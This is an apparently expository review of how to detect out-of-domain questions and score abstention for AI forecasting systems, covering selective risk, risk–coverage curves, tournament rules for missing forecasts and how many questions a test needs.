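A confidence filter can't replace a domain detector when a model is far outside its domain. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), a small model that labels names in financial text made errors in about 95% of sentences on general topics far from finance, so there was no reliable group of answers for a filter to keep. The paper recommends detecting such text first and sending it to a person, then using a confidence filter on the rest, but it doesn't test a detector.

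*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests a monitor for changed conditions on decision systems built from two language models. Each system had to keep its error rate at or below 10% on the cases it answered, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. Each model went through 27 tests, covering three training runs in each of nine changed environments. With a rule that used only the model's uncertainty, the system exceeded the limit in five tests for one model and three for the other. With the monitor, it exceeded the limit in four and six tests, respectively. The monitor therefore gave no clear improvement, with ten failures in 54 tests compared with eight without it. The intended failure rate would allow about five.

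### Four kinds of question that differ from the usual ones

Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 account of the Forecasting Research Institute's open problems describes four ways in which questions can differ from those that AI forecasters answer well:

| Change | Example | What could flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If Torres becomes mayor, will unemployment be high next year? | A check of the question's form |
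| Causal | Would a Torres victory raise unemployment? | A check for an outcome that could settle it |
| AI progress | Will AI solve a famous mathematical problem this year? | A record of past errors on the topic |
| Long horizon | Will the mine still be operating in 2050? | The number of days until the question settles |

Embedding distance could miss all four questions, since each shares its subject and most of its words with ordinary questions. Simple rules would catch the long-range question and most conditional ones.

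About a year earlier, the institute tested models on conditional questions, and the models seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and believe AI is still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

Causal questions are harder to test because no single outcome can settle them. A conditional forecast can look causal when it isn't. Suppose Luis Vega is the sitting mayor, and voters are more likely to choose Ana Torres if the economy is bad. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad on election day, and the winner has no effect on it:

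| Economy on election day | Chance that Torres wins | Chance of high unemployment next year |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

Unemployment will be high after 53% of Torres's victories but only 33% of her defeats, although she doesn't cause any of it. Comparing victories and defeats within each row removes the false effect. A forecaster can do this for more variables, but ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

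The institute's experts said that telling a model to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't fix its forecasts of AI progress, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences. Asking for a forecast conditional on superintelligence arriving by 2030 might work better, but only if the model is good at conditional questions.

It is easy to detect that a question has a long horizon, but very hard to test how accurate long-range forecasts are. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only human forecasters.

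### The 5% forecast on a Millennium Prize problem

In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The forecast's Brier score was $(0.05-1)^2 \approx 0.90$.

One such miss is evidence that the question was outside the forecasters' domain, because the outcome was ten times as likely under a forecast of 50% as under one of 5%, and top forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in earlier years. It isn't proof, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20.

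Nobody appears to have run any of the detectors on this question, but their likely results are fairly clear:

| Detector | Would it have flagged the question? |
|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Only if AI progress had its own category and a record of past errors |
| Embedding distance | Probably not; similar questions about earlier years would be close neighbours, and all would have settled no |
| Mahalanobis distance | Probably not, because the wording was familiar |
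| Disagreement | Unclear |
| Too few search results | No, because both AI and the prize problems get plenty of coverage |

The question was familiar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how its panel, which includes 60 superforecasters, considered when AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Disagreement between experts might have given some warning, but it wouldn't have singled out this question, because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found substantial disagreement across all its questions about AI.

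The best candidate is therefore a record of past errors on AI progress. But a flag alone wouldn't have produced a better forecast, because the obvious fallbacks were just as wrong. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began, which gives a base rate of about 4% a year. The median expert in the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is:

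$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 6\% \text{ a year}$$

A system that flagged the question and deferred to either number would have done about equally badly. It could instead have warned the reader that forecasts on this topic tend to be too low, or looked for more specific evidence. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). He said this after the announcement, so his account may exaggerate how clear the signs were beforehand.

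A monitor could also track how often people or AI systems solve open problems and raise an alarm when the rate jumps. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. Much of that evidence arrived after the 5% forecast, so the alarm might have come too late, as it can with any monitor that waits for outcomes.

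The exact wording of a question also matters. ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* explains that, under the prize rules, a solution must be published in a reviewed journal and undergo two years of scrutiny. A question about whether AI would win the prize in 2026 would therefore resolve to no, and a forecast of 5% would have been too high.

### Selective forecasting of numerical series

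Researchers have much better evidence on when to withhold forecasts of numerical series, such as monthly tourist arrivals. Each series has a fixed form and time horizon, and a long history provides many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when a forecasting model would make large errors. They made forecasts at many past dates and ranked each error against others from the same series. The second model learned to predict this rank from features of the data preceding each forecast, such as trend and seasonality, so it can reject a forecast before the first model makes it.

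They trained the method on one collection of time series and applied it to another. The data came from two forecasting competitions, M1 and M3, and a collection of tourism series. The forecasts covered the next six months or four quarters. The table gives the error for one of their two forecasting models when the system aimed to reject 40% of forecasts. Error is measured by sMAPE, the average gap between forecast and outcome relative to their size.

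| Data | Nothing rejected | Metalearning | Recent variation in errors | Width of prediction interval | Perfect rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.325 | 0.172 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.272 | 0.180 | 0.236 | 0.259 | 0.144 |
| M1, quarterly | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.033 |

Metalearning reduced the error by 25%, 34% and 71%, with similar reductions for the other forecasting model. Rejecting the forecasts with the widest prediction intervals, the usual sign of uncertainty, made the monthly tourism results worse. On this new data, the rejected forecasts were more accurate on average than the ones kept.

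The researchers obtained these results after adapting the second model with earlier outcomes from the new collection. Without that step, the model was noticeably worse at ranking errors. The method therefore works best in a new domain once some outcomes from that domain are available, so it helps little with the first question on a new subject such as Peruvian mining. The results also don't show whether the rejected forecasts were worse than a fallback. Many may have covered volatile months that any method would forecast badly.

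Xie and Alsinglawi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, used relationships between series instead. Suppose electricity use in two neighbouring towns normally rises and falls together. If a forecast has one rising while the other falls, the forecast is suspicious even if each line looks plausible alone. Their method learns a weight $A_{ij}$ for how closely series $i$ and $j$ move together, then scores a forecast $\hat y$ of $D$ series over $H$ time steps:

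$$E = \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_{h,i} - \hat y_{h,j})^2$$

A higher score is a reason to abstain. Tests of this approach covered four forecasting models and seven datasets: electricity use, traffic, weather and four sets of measurements from electricity transformers. The thresholds for abstaining were set on earlier data to keep half the forecasts. Squared error fell by 12% to 24% on weather and by 12% to 26% on electricity use. On traffic, the change ranged from a 9.5% reduction to a 9% increase.

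The thresholds didn't always carry over to later data. On one transformer dataset, the rule accepted no forecasts for three of the four models. On another, one model's error was the same with and without abstention, which suggests that the rule accepted every forecast. Some of the larger reductions in error on the transformer data are also hard to interpret, because the rule may have kept far fewer than half the forecasts.

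### Correcting forecasts by source

Declining isn't the only response to a kind of question on which a model does badly. If its errors follow a pattern, the developer can correct them. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster does this separately for each of ForecastBench's nine sources, such as Polymarket or a database of economic statistics. For a forecast $p$ on a question from source $s$, the corrected forecast is:

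$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s\bigr)$$

All sources share the same $a$ and $b$. A value of $a$ below 1 makes every forecast less extreme, while $b$ moves them all towards yes or no. The offset $\delta_s$ is an extra adjustment for source $s$. With $a=0.8$, $b=0$ and $\delta_s=-0.5$, a forecast of 85% becomes 71%. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so a source with few settled questions stays close to the general correction.

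An offset can correct a source on which the model's probabilities are consistently too high, but not one on which they are too extreme in both directions. Suppose the model gives 90% and 10% when it should give 80% and 20%. An offset that lowers the 90% to 80% also lowers the 10% to 5%, so that source needs its own value of $a$.

Correcting by source has brought only small benefits. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, it raised the score on ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50, by 0.98 points with market prices and 1.80 without them. A single correction for all sources raised it by 0.72 and 1.48 points. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, there was no statistically clear gain. The Gemini result may also be slightly inflated, because other forecasts on the same question could remain in the data used to fit the correction.

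A new source has no settled questions from which to calculate an offset, so this method works only after the system has been wrong often enough to learn the pattern. It suits familiar sources with stable errors, but a detector has to handle questions from unfamiliar sources.

### Evidence on event questions

There is very little direct evidence that these detectors work for questions about events. No published study appears to have used a topic classifier, embedding distance or Mahalanobis distance to flag event questions, and then checked whether the model did worse than a fallback on the flagged ones.

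The closest results address only parts of the problem. Sarfati and colleagues used Al Jazeera questions to show that unfamiliar questions can cause trouble, but they didn't test a way to detect such questions. Tiwari and colleagues could partly predict when a model would beat an existing forecast, but their predictor learned from past results and didn't detect new kinds of question.

Researchers could run a better test with ForecastBench by setting each detector's threshold on eight of its sources, treating the ninth as new, and checking whether the detector flags the questions on which the model scores worst relative to the fallback. Repeating this for each source would take little time because many of the questions have already resolved. To test whether detectors notice changed patterns within a familiar topic, researchers could instead split one source by date, for example at a sudden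 fall in copper prices.

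## Scoring abstention and out-of-domain detection

A detector or abstention rule separates the questions a system answers from those it declines. There are many ways to score that separation, and some can make a useless system look good or hide that a system has declined nearly everything.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector ranks ten questions from most to least unusual. Three of them are out of domain, and they come 1st, 2nd and 5th.

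A detector's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen out-of-domain question as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Three out-of-domain questions and seven ordinary ones make $3 \times 7 = 21$ pairs. The out-of-domain questions in 1st and 2nd place each outrank all seven ordinary questions, and the one in 5th place outranks five, so the AUROC is $19/21 \approx 0.90$.

Precision is the share of flagged questions that really are out of domain, and recall is the share of out-of-domain questions that the detector flags. Loosening the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises this trade-off. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each point where the detector catches another out-of-domain question. If there are three such questions and the detector flags them first, second and fifth as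 the threshold loosens, the average is $(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 \approx 0.87$.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of ordinary questions that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the out-of-domain ones. With only three out-of-domain questions, the detector must catch all three to reach 95%, and at that threshold it also flags two of the seven ordinary questions, or 29%.

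The last column below shows what happens if ten similar questions replace each ordinary one, so that out-of-domain questions become rare:

| Measure | Question it answers | 3 of 10 out of domain | 3 of 73 out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well does the detector rank the two groups? | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision–recall area | How often is a flag correct, averaged over thresholds? | 0.87 | 0.71 |
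| False-positive rate at 95% recall | How many ordinary questions are lost in catching nearly all the others? | 29% | 29% |

Only the precision–recall area depends on how rare out-of-domain questions are. Calculated this way, the area for a random ranking would average about 0.45 if 3 of 10 questions were out of domain and 0.09 if 3 of 73 were, so readers need the number of questions of each kind to interpret the area.

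A detector's precision is much lower when out-of-domain questions are rare. If 200 of 1,000 questions are out of domain, and a detector flags 190 of them along with 320 of the 800 ordinary ones, its precision is $190/510 \approx 37\%$. The system then answers only the remaining 490 questions, a coverage of 49%. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions are out of domain, the same detection and false-alarm rates give a precision of about 11%, so about nine in ten flags are false alarms.

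The AUROC is the same in both cases, and it may look excellent. A detector that flags 40% of ordinary questions at 95% recall has an AUROC of about 0.91 if its scores are normally distributed with the same variance in each group.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the fallback. Suppose the model beats the fallback by an average of 0.02 Brier points on ordinary questions and loses to it by 0.10 on out-of-domain ones. Every false alarm then gives up 0.02, and every correct flag saves 0.10. The table also includes a stricter threshold for flagging, which catches 80% of out-of-domain questions:

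| Out-of-domain questions per 1,000 | Share caught | Ordinary questions flagged | Precision | Coverage | Change in average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 320 | 37% | 49% | 0.013 better |
| 200 | 80% | 116 | 58% | 72% | 0.014 better |
| 50 | 95% | 380 | 11% | 57% | 0.003 worse |
| 50 | 80% | 138 | 22% | 82% | 0.001 better |

With 50 out-of-domain questions, the detector makes the forecasting system worse at 95% recall and slightly better at 80%. Researchers use 95% recall as a convention for comparing detectors, but a developer has no reason to run a forecasting system at that threshold unless missed questions are very harmful.

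### Who decides what is out of domain

All these measures need a label for each question, and the tester chooses the labels. For the forecaster with a record on Latin American politics and business, a tester who uses malaria drug trials as the out-of-domain questions will probably get a high AUROC, because the vocabulary is so different. A tester who uses mines in Zambia, or the same Peruvian mine in 2050, will probably get a much lower one from the same detector. Each choice is defensible, so a single AUROC for "out-of-domain detection" is weak evidence of how good the detector is.

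Testers can limit the problem by publishing their labelling rule before the test and reporting each type of shift separately. They should also check whether the model's advantage over the fallback differs between the labelled groups. If the advantage is as large on the Zambian mines as on the Latin American questions, a detector that fails to separate the two does little harm.

### One outcome cannot grade a probability

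Declining to forecast is harder to grade than declining a factual question. The answer to a factual question would have been right or wrong, but a 70% forecast can be good even if the event doesn't happen.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has an example of how misleading one outcome can be. It uses a logarithmic score on which 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Suppose an event really has an 80% chance:

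| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 |

The 99% forecast scores higher four times out of five, although it is much worse. Counting an abstention as correct whenever the forecast would have scored badly creates the same problem, because much of the credit would be for luck. Tests of abstention in forecasting therefore have to compare averages over groups of questions, such as the model's average gain over the fallback on questions it answered and on questions it declined.

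### The risk–coverage curve

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives the standard definitions of coverage and selective risk, which work with any measure of error and so can be used with squared error on forecasts. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk as the system answers more questions, starting with the one it is most confident about.

This invented example ranks ten forecasts by a confidence signal. The fallback is a base rate of 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every question. The last column shows the average error over all ten questions if the system answers down to that row and uses the fallback for the rest.

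| Forecast | Happened? | Squared error | Coverage | Selective risk | Score with fallback filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 10% | 0.010 | 0.226 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.202 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 30% | 0.020 | 0.181 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 | 40% | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 | 50% | 0.118 | 0.184 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 60% | 0.105 | 0.163 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 | 70% | 0.103 | 0.147 |
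| 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 80% | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 90% | 0.138 | 0.149 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 | 100% | 0.173 | 0.173 |

The area under the curve summarises the whole ordering, and lower is better. With ten forecasts, it is the average of the selective risk column, 0.081. A random ordering would average 0.173, because leaving out questions at random doesn't change the expected error. The best possible ordering, from smallest error to largest, would give 0.059. No signal could reliably reach that figure, because that would require predicting which good forecasts would be unlucky.

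The signal does no better than the forecasts themselves, which already show which outcomes the model considers nearly certain. Sorting by the signal gives an area of 0.081, which looks like a success on its own, but sorting the same forecasts by their distance from 50%, with ties in random order, gives 0.079.

The best number of questions to answer also differs between the last two columns. Selective risk is lowest when the system answers one or two questions, but the score with the fallback filled in is best when it answers eight, because the forecasts of 30% and 60% are worse than the system's best ones but still better than the base rate.

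### Choosing near-certain questions

A system can get a very low selective risk by answering only easy questions. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are accurate, a system that copied them and declined everything else would have an expected Brier score of at most $0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.048$. The price that forecasters saw scored 0.084 over a broad set of settled market questions, so the system would look almost twice as good as the market even though it only copied market prices.

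Filling in the fallback removes this advantage. Let $A$ be the questions that the system answers, $D$ those it declines, $p_i$ its forecasts and $m_i$ the fallback's. The filled-in score is:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in A}(p_i-y_i)^2 + \sum_{i \in D}(m_i-y_i)^2\right]$$

The declined questions cancel in a comparison with the fallback alone, which leaves:

$$S_{\text{fallback}} - S = \text{coverage} \times \text{average gain on answered questions}$$

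The system that copies near-certain prices has a gain of zero, so it ties with the market. The formula also stops a system from looking good because of a few excellent forecasts. A system that answers 10% of questions with an average gain of 0.05 improves the overall score by 0.005, while one that answers 40% with a gain of 0.02 improves it by 0.008.

### Comparing systems at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues show how single scores fail on factual questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Per 10,000 questions:

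| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 495 | 5 | 9,500 |
| Bold model | 7,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

The cautious model does far better on the share of wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but far worse on accuracy, the share of right answers (4.95% against 72%). Each score implicitly assigns a value to abstention. Accuracy counts it the same as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers counts it the same as a right one, and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers puts it halfway between.

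Neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the bold model might also get 99% right on its most confident 5%. A fair comparison uses matched coverage. The tester sets any adjustable threshold so that both systems answer the same share of the same questions, then compares their selective risks. For example, a model trained to abstain might answer six of the ten questions in the risk–coverage table with a selective risk of 0.12. The table's system does better at the same 60% coverage, with a risk of 0.105, but ten questions are far too few to show which system is better.

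For right-or-wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues separate the effects of better answers and better abstention with an exact formula for the risk at coverage $c$:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. In the earlier example, the model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and the filter withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, so the risk is $0.571 - 0 - 0.429 \times 0.833 \approx 0.21$. Declining at random would give a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 0.40 and leave the risk at 0.40.

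### Choosing easy topics

Even when systems are compared at the same coverage, one can lower its risk by answering only on easy topics. Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a new vaccine will appear next month, with an average squared error of 0.01, and 100 about whether a share price will rise, with an average of 0.25. At 50% coverage, a signal that detects only the topic would lead the system to answer only the vaccine questions, and the pooled risk would fall from 0.13 to 0.01. If the tester instead requires the system to answer half the questions in each topic, the risk stays at 0.13, because the signal doesn't distinguish between questions on the same topic.

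Detecting hard topics is useful, but a simple list of topics could do it. To show that a model recognises gaps in its knowledge about particular questions, evaluators need to test whether it can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't within the same topic.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reports both results for models that moderate online content. Six language models decided whether about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks were unsafe, and the table gives their error rates when each kept only its most confident half:

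| Model | All items answered | Pooled, most confident half | Most confident half of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.084 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.084 | 0.097 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.332 | 0.299 |

Pooling made three of the models look better, but by 0.013 at most. Hu concludes that the two methods give broadly similar results and that the models weren't just dropping whole benchmarks. That conclusion is fair for most of the models, so the effect in the vaccine example isn't inevitable.

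For OLMo, pooling made the result clearly worse, probably because the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy on different benchmarks. On BeaverTails, it missed 94% of harmful items and was wrong about half the time, yet its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 95%. On Aegis, it was wrong about 31% of the time, and its confidence was close to its accuracy. Ranking the pooled decisions by confidence would therefore keep many of the bad BeaverTails decisions and drop better ones from Aegis. A forecaster that is overconfident on one topic could have the same problem, so testers should report both pooled and unpooled figures.

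Hu's results also show why a calibration score can't replace a risk–coverage curve. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models but the second-worst area under the curve. Adjusting each model's confidence with a single correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but didn't change the order of the items, so the curves stayed the same.

The usual ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but don't easily apply to tournaments with many topics and time horizons (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*).

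### How tournaments treat missing forecasts

Every tournament has to decide what a blank is worth, and its decision determines whether declining can ever pay.

ForecastBench requires every model to forecast every question and treats a blank as an error by the model. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, explain that the benchmark fills blanks on market questions with the crowd's forecast on the day forecasts are due, and blanks on dataset questions with 50%. They accept that the crowd's forecast may seem too generous, but they didn't want forecasters to gain an advantage just by copying prices from the markets' websites. (Dominus reports that the benchmark fills missing forecasts with 50%, without separating the two kinds of question, but also found that its "imputed forecaster" matched the market price on every settled market question.)

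Under this rule, a model with nothing to add to the market price would do better by leaving a market question blank than by copying the price in its prompt, because the price that fills a blank is ten days newer. On 3,175 settled questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one scored 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, where lower is better. A model can't leave many questions blank, because the leaderboard requires 95% coverage. On dataset questions, a model would do better to answer, since almost any sensible base rate beats the 50% that fills a blank.

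Metaculus gives forecasters a peer score of zero on any question they skip. The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, so zero means the forecaster's logarithmic score equals the average of the others'. Metaculus ranks forecasters by their total peer score and divides the prize money in proportion to its square, which strongly encourages them to answer every question.

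Unanswered questions had a large effect on rankings in the spring 2026 bot tournament, which had 297 scored questions. Metaculus reports that two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 18.3 points a question but finished behind SynapseSeer, which averaged 16.9 and answered about 70 more questions. Bots can also miss questions because of software faults. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) mentions a bot that lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

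Metaculus has a good reason to use totals, since a high average on a few questions may be luck. But under this rule, declining a question earns the same score as matching the average competitor. A strong bot will probably beat the average of 173 bots on nearly every question, so it should almost never decline, even when a market or a professional forecaster would do much better. Neither tournament's ranking can therefore measure how well a bot recognises when to hand a question over.

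Some organisers set a minimum coverage instead. *Pairwise Comparisons* (Bracher, 2020) describes a comparison of COVID-19 forecasts that included only models covering at least half of the US states and at least 12 of 15 weeks. This excludes forecasters who submit very few forecasts, but those who qualify can still skip the hardest weeks.

ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's Brier score and estimates the difficulty of dataset questions statistically. As a simplified example, suppose forecasters' Brier scores average 0.05 on an easy question and 0.25 on a hard one. A model that scores 0.06 on the easy question is 0.01 worse than average, while one that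 scores 0.20 on the hard question is 0.05 better than average, although its raw score is worse.

This removes most of the reward for choosing easy questions, but it may create a small reward for choosing uncertain ones. Dominus found that the average forecaster's adjusted score was better by 0.035 on questions priced near 50% than on near-certain ones. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013.

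### How many questions a test needs

To compare a model with its fallback, a tester takes the difference between their squared errors on each question and averages it. If the differences have a standard deviation $s$ and the true average is $\delta$, the number of independent questions needed is:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the test needs $(2.8 \times 0.2/0.02)^2 = 784$ questions. With half as many, the tester would miss a real difference of this size about half the time.

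A gap of 0.02 is not small. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported exactly that difference between superforecasters (0.081) and the best language model (0.101). Since the Forecasting Research Institute now puts the leading systems near parity, the interesting gaps are probably smaller, and halving the gap quadruples the number of questions:

| Independent questions | Smallest difference a test detects with 80% power |
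|---|---|
| 64 | 0.070 |
| 300 | 0.032 |
| 784 | 0.020 |
| 1,515 | 0.014 |
| 3,136 | 0.010 |

These figures assume a standard deviation of 0.2. It will be smaller for two forecasters who usually agree, and if it is 0.1, a quarter as many questions are enough.

Several well-known tests are at the small end of this range. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live comparison between an AI forecaster and market prices on 64 questions, which its developers considered too few to tell the two apart. The professional and bot teams in the spring Metaculus tournament shared 99 questions. The reported interval for the gap between them, from −4.87 to 2.37 points, implies that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a much larger benchmark, with 1,515 yes-or-no questions and 392 numerical ones.

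Abstaining makes the requirement harder to meet, because the questions a system declines provide no information about its gain. At 50% coverage, the tester needs about 1,570 questions to get 784 answers. Testing five types of shift separately could take 784 answers for each type, and has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm unless the tester corrects for running multiple tests.

Related questions add less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 784 answers come in groups of ten, with each group depending on one event, such as a fall in the copper price, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ times as many answers, or about 2,200.

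When there is no simple formula for a measure's confidence interval, as with the area under a risk–coverage curve, testers can use a bootstrap. They sample questions from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the measure, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Hu did this with 2,000 samples and got an area of 0.082 for Gemma (0.068 to 0.097) and 0.096 for the smaller Qwen (0.079 to 0.116). The intervals overlapped even with 1,400 items. For forecasts, testers should resample whole groups of related questions, or the interval will be too narrow.

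### A minimum report

Anyone claiming that a forecasting system abstains on the right questions should report at least its coverage, its selective risk, its score when the fallback replaces each abstention, its results for each type of shift, and confidence intervals. They should also name the fallback and fix the threshold before looking at the test questions.

An invented system tested on 2,000 questions shows why all of these are needed. The intervals assume independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.2:

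| Questions | Number | Coverage | Selective risk | Fallback alone | Fallback filled in | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,600 | 80% | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.164 | 0.016 (0.007 to 0.025) |
| New topic | 200 | 30% | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.203 | −0.003 (−0.018 to 0.012) |
| Longer horizon | 200 | 90% | 0.260 | 0.210 | 0.255 | −0.045 (−0.071 to −0.019) |
| All | 2,000 | 76% | 0.165 | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.016) |

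The bottom row shows that the system is slightly better than its fallback overall. The other rows show that it declines most questions on new topics, where it has no clear advantage, but answers nearly all the long-range ones, where it does much worse than the fallback. Sending every long-range question to the fallback would raise the overall improvement from 0.008 to about 0.0125, though the developer would need to confirm this on new questions.
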